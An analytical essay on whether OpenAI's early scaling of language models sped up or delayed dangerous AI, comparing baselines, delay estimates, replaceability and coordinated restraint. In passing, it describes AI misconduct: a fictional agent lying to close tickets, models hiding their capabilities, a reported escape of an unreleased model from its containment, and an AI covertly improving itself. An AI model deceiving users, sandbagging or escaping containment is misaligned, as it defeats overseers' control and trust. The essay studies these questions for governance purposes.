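| 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

The last column comes from the inequality $v\,b > a$. Waiting a year adds 12 months before takeoff but shortens takeoff by 6.8 months, so pressing on is better only if a month of takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 ordinary months. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at any stage, which means $v = 1$ for learning, so waiting is better in every row. Christiano would reject this assumption because he expects research on nearly dangerous systems to be much more productive.

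The table's figures also depend on chips accumulating at full speed while nobody uses them for research. If laboratories had never scaled, most of those chips would not exist. If compute grows only 40 percent during the year of waiting, roughly the rate at which chips get cheaper, and then resumes its fast growth, takeoff lasts 16.2 months and pressing on is better only if $v$ exceeds 6.6. So the catch-up argument is much stronger against a pause in 2026, with chip factories already running, than against holding back in 2020. Gan's parameters are illustrative, and some come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs.

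### Why six weeks became two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the main training run on general data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated this effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

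Only about 6 percent of the six-week delay remains because Anthropic postponed pretraining but continued its other work. Its researchers can keep running experiments, finding better algorithms and improving existing models with further training. When pretraining starts in January, it benefits from six more weeks of that work, so later models may hardly be late.

The group's estimates for other kinds of restraint are much larger:

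| Restraint | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining, research continues | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Cap of 15 percent on the compute used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

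The last estimate comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the phase in which AI rapidly improves AI. Their example company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, so the cap would remove about three quarters of its research compute, the input research depends on most in the model. In a related version of the model, cutting research compute tenfold makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

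Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. A repeated wait causes a delay longer than the wait itself because it slows the research behind every later model. The delay is still only a few months because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good.

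Rivals further reduce the effect of one laboratory's delay. If Anthropic stopped all research, OpenAI and Google would continue, and the date of the first dangerous system would depend on them. They might slow down a little, because they would have less to copy. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to learn from or steal.

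In a joint delay, rivals don't fill the gap, and if the delay covers research as well as pretraining, companies can't compensate by shifting resources from one to the other. The estimate of two or three days therefore doesn't apply to baseline 3, in which all leading laboratories hold back together. A participant in a joint delay may also cheat. In Gan's example, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, after which growing compute leaves too little time to respond to a secret advance. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

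The estimate is also a poor guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had held back in 2020. Every large laboratory in 2026 already knows that scaling works, but Google and DeepMind were not convinced in 2020, and GPT-3 persuaded them. A model of chips, algorithms and research speed leaves out the bet's influence on what rivals believed, which may have been its largest effect.

### Manheim's quiet history

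David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, wrote a fictional alternative history in which nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never talks to the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exists.

In a scenario without early scaling, neural networks still transform image recognition and machine translation research still produces the transformer, but companies adopt the new methods years later. The first very large language models, with abilities somewhere between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, are sold as an unremarkable cloud service. In 2025 their use spreads across offices, where they handle help desks and procurement. Nobody spends much on human feedback or safeguards, and when a customer-service agent starts lying to close tickets faster, companies respond by buying monitoring dashboards.

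Manheim describes a scenario with "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending". Hobbyists are the first to notice that much larger training sets help. Google, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors quietly copy the idea, and by the start of 2027 they are putting billions of dollars into models on that year's hardware. Progress seems to level off because the models are hiding what they can do. Safety becomes urgent only after people have handed over much of the economy.

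His target is the belief that without safety-minded laboratories the world would have had more time and used it well. The story contradicts this, but only with the help of several assumptions:

- The safety-minded founders were the main reason anyone scaled early, so removing them costs years.
- The technical ingredients arrive without them.
- The supply of chips grows quickly even though few people want them for AI.
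- Large companies move from modest models to billion-dollar ones within a year or two.
- Nobody else develops a serious concern about AI risk in the meantime.

The scenario's assumption about chips relies most on invented events. Manheim has European regulators force ASML, the Dutch firm with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, to share its technology during the pandemic. Without that event, the companies of 2027 would probably have run into the shortage implied by Nvidia's accounts and Epoch AI's lead times, and the scenario would have ended with slower progress. Some details are also far-fetched. Training sets grow from trillions of tokens to quintillions within months, and a single quintillion is more than three million times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

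Judging from Manheim's replies, commenters objected that language models would have developed in much the same way whoever led the field, and that engineers would have noticed the risks themselves. He answered that people who say this treat technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would really have concentrated on language models if they had led AI, and pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades when the market lost interest, as did nuclear power. He also argued that the ideas used to think about the risks took a decade of theory and debate to develop, which doesn't happen in his counterfactual history.

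Solar power shows that a promising technology can go a long time without investment. It is a weaker guide to language models, which needed no new factories at first and which Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were already enlarging before GPT-3. But those companies had OpenAI's GPT-2 as an example, so their record doesn't show what they would have done if OpenAI had never existed. Manheim's reply about risk is harder to assess, because his scenario removes the early theorists and also assumes that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. The lack of attention to safety follows from these assumptions, so it can't count as a finding.

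Manheim himself wrote that "none of this is evidence". An invented history can show that a sequence of events is coherent, which refutes the claim that a later start must have been safer. It can also show what a conclusion depends on, as the ASML episode does, but not how likely the sequence was. Each vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If five independent assumptions each have an 80 percent chance of being true, there is only a 33 percent chance that all of them are.

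Formal models share part of this weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits Davidson's takeoff model mainly with making its assumptions explicit, and notes that nobody has systematically and independently replicated or stress-tested it. But a reader can change one number in a model, such as the growth of chip supply in Gan's equations, and see how the result changes. A reader of Manheim's story has no similar way to work out how much less explosive its ending would be if ASML kept its monopoly.

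## How the verdict changes with the baseline

Google or DeepMind would probably have trained a model like GPT-3 within a year or two of OpenAI. Defenders of the early-scaling bet can therefore argue that OpenAI did little harm by starting a race that was about to start anyway. But those rivals would also have put the idle hardware to use, so the bet can't have done much to reduce the overhang of unused computing power. Critics who say that OpenAI started the race several years early have to accept that, without OpenAI, more unused computing power might have built up over those years.

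### The symmetry of replaceability

The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised the replaceability argument with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's own contribution is well below 100 lives. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity warned that people often misuse the argument to ignore the direct harm a job does, and noted that a skilled job may stay unfilled if nobody suitable is available.

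Suppose the bet would have done an amount of good $g$ and an amount of harm $h$ if nobody else had been going to scale, and that rivals would have produced a share $r$ of both anyway. OpenAI's own net effect is then

$$(1-r)(g-h)$$

A larger $r$ brings the result closer to zero but never changes its sign. If $g = 2$, $h = 10$ and $r = 0.9$, the net effect is $-0.8$. A defender who applies replaceability only to the harm gets $2 - 1 = +1$, which makes a harmful decision look good. If $g = 10$ and $h = 2$ with the same $r$, the net effect is $+0.8$, but a critic who applies replaceability only to the benefit gets $1 - 2 = -1$.

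The formula assumes that a rival would have done the same good and harm in the same proportion. This assumption fails where OpenAI differed from its likely replacement. The philosopher William MacAskill relied on such a difference when he argued that an altruist may take a lucrative job on Wall Street, because somebody else would otherwise take it and wouldn't donate the salary. A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog replied that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not have undone their damage by giving away everything they ever earned. This objection is strong if the altruist adds to the damage, but much weaker if the bank would otherwise have hired someone equally harmful.

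One way to judge OpenAI is to ask whether it was more careful than the company that would have gone first in its place. A participant in a 2023 online discussion guessed that OpenAI was better than about 90 percent of the companies that might have led the field, and credited its charter, unusual non-profit structure and published safety plans. The participant still thought these advantages were too small to make up for OpenAI speeding up AI development by years.

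### A world limited by compute and a world limited by ideas

That discussion took place under the post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, in which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) argued that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk from AI. The participant replied by describing two deliberately oversimplified worlds.

Under the first baseline, AGI arrives once compute is cheap enough, and nothing OpenAI does can change the date. Early scaling is then purely beneficial, because it brings GPT-3 and GPT-4 forward but not AGI, which gives researchers more time with the intermediate models and the public an earlier warning.

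In the second scenario, AGI depends on a series of discoveries that people have to make roughly in order, and the price of compute is irrelevant. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is one of these steps. Taking it early brings every later step forward, including AGI, and attracts more people to the work. The participant thought the real world was closer to this scenario and guessed, without much confidence, that something like ChatGPT would have appeared three to seven years later without OpenAI.

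The evidence on chips and spending fits neither world well. Most of the overhang in 2020 was money that companies had but saw no good reason to spend on a language model. They needed a demonstration, which makes the field look limited by ideas. Once they had seen one, they could have multiplied their spending quickly, so a late start would have delayed progress less than a pure shortage of ideas implies.

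Another participant objected that even in a world limited by ideas, OpenAI had wasted little useful time. Much early writing on AI safety assumed that an AGI would be like an ordinary computer program, pursuing a fixed goal literally. Language models turned out differently, so on this view most safety research done before them would have produced nothing useful. The preparation time that matters runs from when researchers can make real progress on the problem to when AGI arrives.

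The first participant accepted this way of putting it, but asked whether scaling early had given people more time to prepare. If the gap between language models and AGI is about the same whenever language models arrive, building them earlier also brings AGI forward and leaves the preparation time unchanged. The participant thought this was the most likely case, because language models are useful enough to drive the development of AGI themselves. By the same reasoning, OpenAI gets no credit for alerting the public, because a later model would have caused the same alarm with as much time left to respond.

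A different argument for scaling early is that it leads researchers to find the easy algorithmic improvements sooner, so that progress is limited by compute when AI is most dangerous. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander reconstructs this argument with an AI of IQ 200, which people could probably manage, and one of IQ 1000, which they might not. If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements when the first AI appears, getting to the second requires much more hardware, and buying that much is slow and conspicuous. If many improvements remain, the first AI might find them and turn itself into the second unnoticed. The argument depends on researchers having nearly exhausted the easy improvements by then, and AI systems are still finding new ones.

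A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* put probabilities on a similar pair of worlds. In the first, the technology itself makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent, or zero if companies accelerate. In the second, idle hardware and capital matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. Acceleration would still be better with any figure above 6 percent in place of 50, but the reader offered no evidence that it helps at all in the second world.

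### A scored example

The example below combines these arguments in one calculation. All its dates and weights are stipulated. A year of safety work counts 1 once models of GPT-3's class exist and $w$ before then, and the count runs from 2020 until AI becomes dangerous. If the models arrive in year $m$ and dangerous AI in year $d$, the score is

$$S = w(m-2020) + (d-m)$$

| History | GPT-3-class models | Dangerous AI | Score if $w = 0.2$ | Score if $w = 0.8$ |
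|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 2020 | 2029 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenAI alone holds back | 2020.5 | 2029.1 | 8.7 | 9 |
| All hold back, then catch up | 2025 | 2031 | 7 | 10 |
| All hold back, no catch-up | 2025 | 2034 | 10 | 13 |

In the second row, for instance, half a year at a weight of 0.2 and 8.6 years at full weight add up to 8.7. The bet beats the first two alternatives and loses to the third when early years have a weight of 0.2, but it ties with the first and loses to the other two when that weight is 0.8.

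Let $\Delta m$ be the number of years by which holding back delays the models and $\Delta d$ the number by which it delays dangerous AI. Holding back scores higher than the bet if

$$\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta m} > 1 - w$$

The fraction on the left is the share of the delay that lasts until AI becomes dangerous. It is 0.2 when OpenAI holds back alone, 0.4 when everyone holds back and then catches up, and 1 when there is no catch-up. The bet therefore stops winning once early years count at least 0.8 in the first case and at least 0.6 in the second. In the third case, it loses if early years count at all. This is the earlier inequality $v\,b > a$ in another form, with the first GPT-3-class model in place of the start of takeoff and $v = 1/w$.

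In a world limited only by compute, the share is 0 and the bet wins unless early years are worth as much as later ones. The share is 1 in a world limited only by ideas, and the bet then loses $w\,\Delta m$. This loss is zero if safety work before language models was worth nothing, which is why the objection about preparation time matters so much.

The year 2029 is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If dangerous AI came two years earlier in all four histories, every score would fall by two and the ranking would stay the same.

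The verdict depends more on when safety work begins to count in full. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to act coherently or to deceive anyone. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more instructive, so an extra year or two now would be very valuable.

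Suppose Amodei is right and full-value years begin only with models like those of 2026, two thirds of the way from 2020 to 2029. If such models also arrive two thirds of the way through the other histories, the scores with $w = 0.2$ are 4.2, 4.1, 3.8 and 5.2. The ranking is unchanged, but the bet's advantage over joint restraint with catch-up shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, and it disappears if an early year counts for more than a third of a full-value year. Amodei's reason for not slowing down in 2023 therefore weakens the case for speeding up in 2020, because most of the years that scaling gained had models too weak to teach much. He also has a stake in the question, since he worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

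Alignment researchers who spoke to Alexander in 2023 disagreed about the value of weaker models. They already had enough work with existing systems and wanted to understand them before the next generation arrived. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. This researcher's view supports a low weight for the years before GPT-3 and a full weight soon afterwards, as in the original table.

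The table omits a course that Alexander describes, in which a company that really wanted gradual progress would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. If OpenAI had scaled in 2020 and the field had then gone slowly enough to delay dangerous AI until 2032, the score would be 12 at either weight. Only joint restraint without catch-up scores higher, and only if early years are weighted at 0.8. Waiting between models lets some hardware accumulate, so each step would be somewhat larger. Still, Altman's argument justifies an early start much better than it justifies the speed that followed.

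### Soares's criticisms of Altman's draft

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit working on AI alignment, commented on a draft of Altman's statement. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* presents his remarks beside the final text. He doubted that releasing a series of weaker systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, which he thought had little to do with how companies deploy their models. If he is right, early scaling adds nothing to takeoff, and $b$ is zero.

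Soares said he was only recording this disagreement and gave no argument for it there. The fairly steady progress since 2020 doesn't refute him, because he predicted a jump at a later stage. Christiano's forecast for the coming year is closer to what Soares expected, though Christiano was previously one of the main defenders of a gradual takeoff.

The draft also said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares agreed that safety and capabilities are often connected, but replied that capabilities were far ahead. He said that if capabilities progress stopped immediately, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to catch up on, such as understanding what happens inside existing models. On this view, time spent studying a given model remains valuable long after a better one becomes possible, which favours Alexander's slow sequence. The years before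 2020 may also matter more, since researchers could have studied the insides of smaller networks too.

He also suggested that a laboratory could do its research in private to avoid speeding up everyone else. That is close to baseline 5, in which OpenAI trains the same models but publishes nothing. OpenAI's own researchers would have had a GPT-3-class model from 2020 while rivals saw no demonstration, so dangerous AI might have come later. But few people outside OpenAI could have used the model for safety work, and a year of study by one company is worth less than a year by the whole field.

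Like the Alignment Forum reader, Soares suspected a rationalisation, which he saw as an excuse for carrying on with "fun/cool work". Altman revised the draft only slightly. He had promised in the draft that deployment would avoid situations with only one chance to get things right, but now wrote that it would "minimize" them. He also added that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. He did not change the sentence stating a preference for a gradual transition.

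### What the score leaves out

The score is measured in years and doesn't reflect who is in the lead when they run out. Alexander describes an argument in which careful developers have a two-year lead, which they can use up at any time by slowing down. According to the argument, they should go at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous and slow down then, when researchers have more instructive models to study. This works only if the lead lasts. Alexander doubted that it would, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had soon built comparable models. Facebook took 20 months, by Cottier's dates, but Alexander was right that the lead wouldn't last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

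Racing can also make each year less useful for safety. Nine years of rushed model releases may produce less safety than seven calm ones, but the table counts every year as equally productive. Responsibility for the rush is hard to assign. Critch, for example, was positive about OpenAI but wanted regulators to sanction Microsoft for reckless releases. One reader replied that Microsoft could release those products only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and that this was fairly predictable.

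Public awareness is Critch's main reason for thinking OpenAI did good. Its products were useful enough to attract attention and unreliable enough to show people what could go wrong, which made the debate less abstract. But the benefit depends on whether people became worried at an earlier stage of AI's development, not just at an earlier date. A participant who thought Google was about six months from its own releases suggested that a slower series of products might have alarmed nobody. If so, the abruptness of OpenAI's releases helped, even though its strategy was meant to make progress gradual.

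In another discussion, participants disagreed about whether the laboratories' leaders had made concern about AI risk respectable. One thought that a chief executive who says AI might kill everyone makes a complete halt more likely, and that most companies would have reassured the public instead. Another answered that eminent scientists already knew the arguments and took them seriously once they saw impressive systems, regardless of who had built them.

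Every delay in dangerous AI also delays useful AI. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Joint restraint without catch-up has the highest score in the table, but it would have delayed similar medical advances by five years. People who expect AI to kill everyone count the same five years as extra life for the whole population. The two sides disagree about the probability of disaster, and choosing a different baseline can't settle that.

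### Matching the baseline to the question

A laboratory deciding alone should compare going ahead with holding back alone. In the example, the two choices differ by 0.3 points or not at all, so the decision depends mostly on things outside the score, such as whether the likely new leader would be less careful. Laboratories can hold back in practice. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial for a company in such a close race, even though forecasters estimated that it delayed dangerous capabilities by a few days.

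Governments can bind several companies at once, so they should consider joint restraint and how it would end. In the example, joint restraint scores 7 points if it ends with full catch-up and 10 if there is no catch-up. It beats the bet's 9 points only if the chance of full catch-up is below one third. A government that wants to slow AI down therefore has to both impose a limit and prevent catch-up after the limit ends.

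The comparison is different in 2026, because the models already exist and every year of delay counts in full. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before companies use each new model for AI research gains only 126 days, or about a third of a point. One can consistently think that OpenAI was right to scale in 2020 and that governments should slow the field down now.

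Blame is also harder to assign if any one of several laboratories would have been enough to start the race. Parfit's early answer was to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by abstaining together, which suggests using baseline 3.

*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, by Petersson, argues that this makes the wrong comparison. Suppose two reviewers both reject a paper, and either rejection would have been enough. If they hadn't both rejected it, one of them might still have done so, and the author would be no better off. Likewise, if the laboratories hadn't all scaled, it might have been because OpenAI alone held back. Blaming the laboratories as a group for the difference between actual history and baseline 3 therefore requires some further reason to think they could have stopped together.

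### Was joint restraint available in 2020?

A coordinated slowdown was hardly an option even in July 2026. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei adds that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

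In 2020 the laboratories had much less reason to seek an agreement. Nobody had seen GPT-3, and few people outside OpenAI expected a larger text predictor to be dangerous or even very useful. An agreement would also have been hard to check. A training run cost about $12 million and would have taken less than a week on a large government supercomputer, whereas the largest runs now need data centres that are difficult to hide. But the agreement would have required little sacrifice. Google and DeepMind would have promised not to build something they had so far chosen not to build, and few companies had the skill to build it.

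Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. For laboratories that care only about the score, the example has a different structure. Without catch-up, holding back together gives 10 points, going ahead gives 9 and holding back alone gives 8.7. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to cooperate if the others will. If holding back had a probability $q$ of bringing the others along, it would have been the better choice for OpenAI when

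$$10q + 8.7(1-q) > 9$$

or when $q$ was above about 23 percent. With full catch-up, no probability would have been high enough.

OpenAI's leaders could reasonably have put $q$ below 23 percent, given how little the other laboratories worried about language models. But they had some control over $q$. OpenAI's charter already committed it to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, so its leaders had considered giving up a race. That promise applied only to the last stage of development. In the emails that *Musk v. Altman* made public, the founders talked about Google and DeepMind as rivals to beat, and OpenAI would have had to approach one of them first to reach an agreement to wait.
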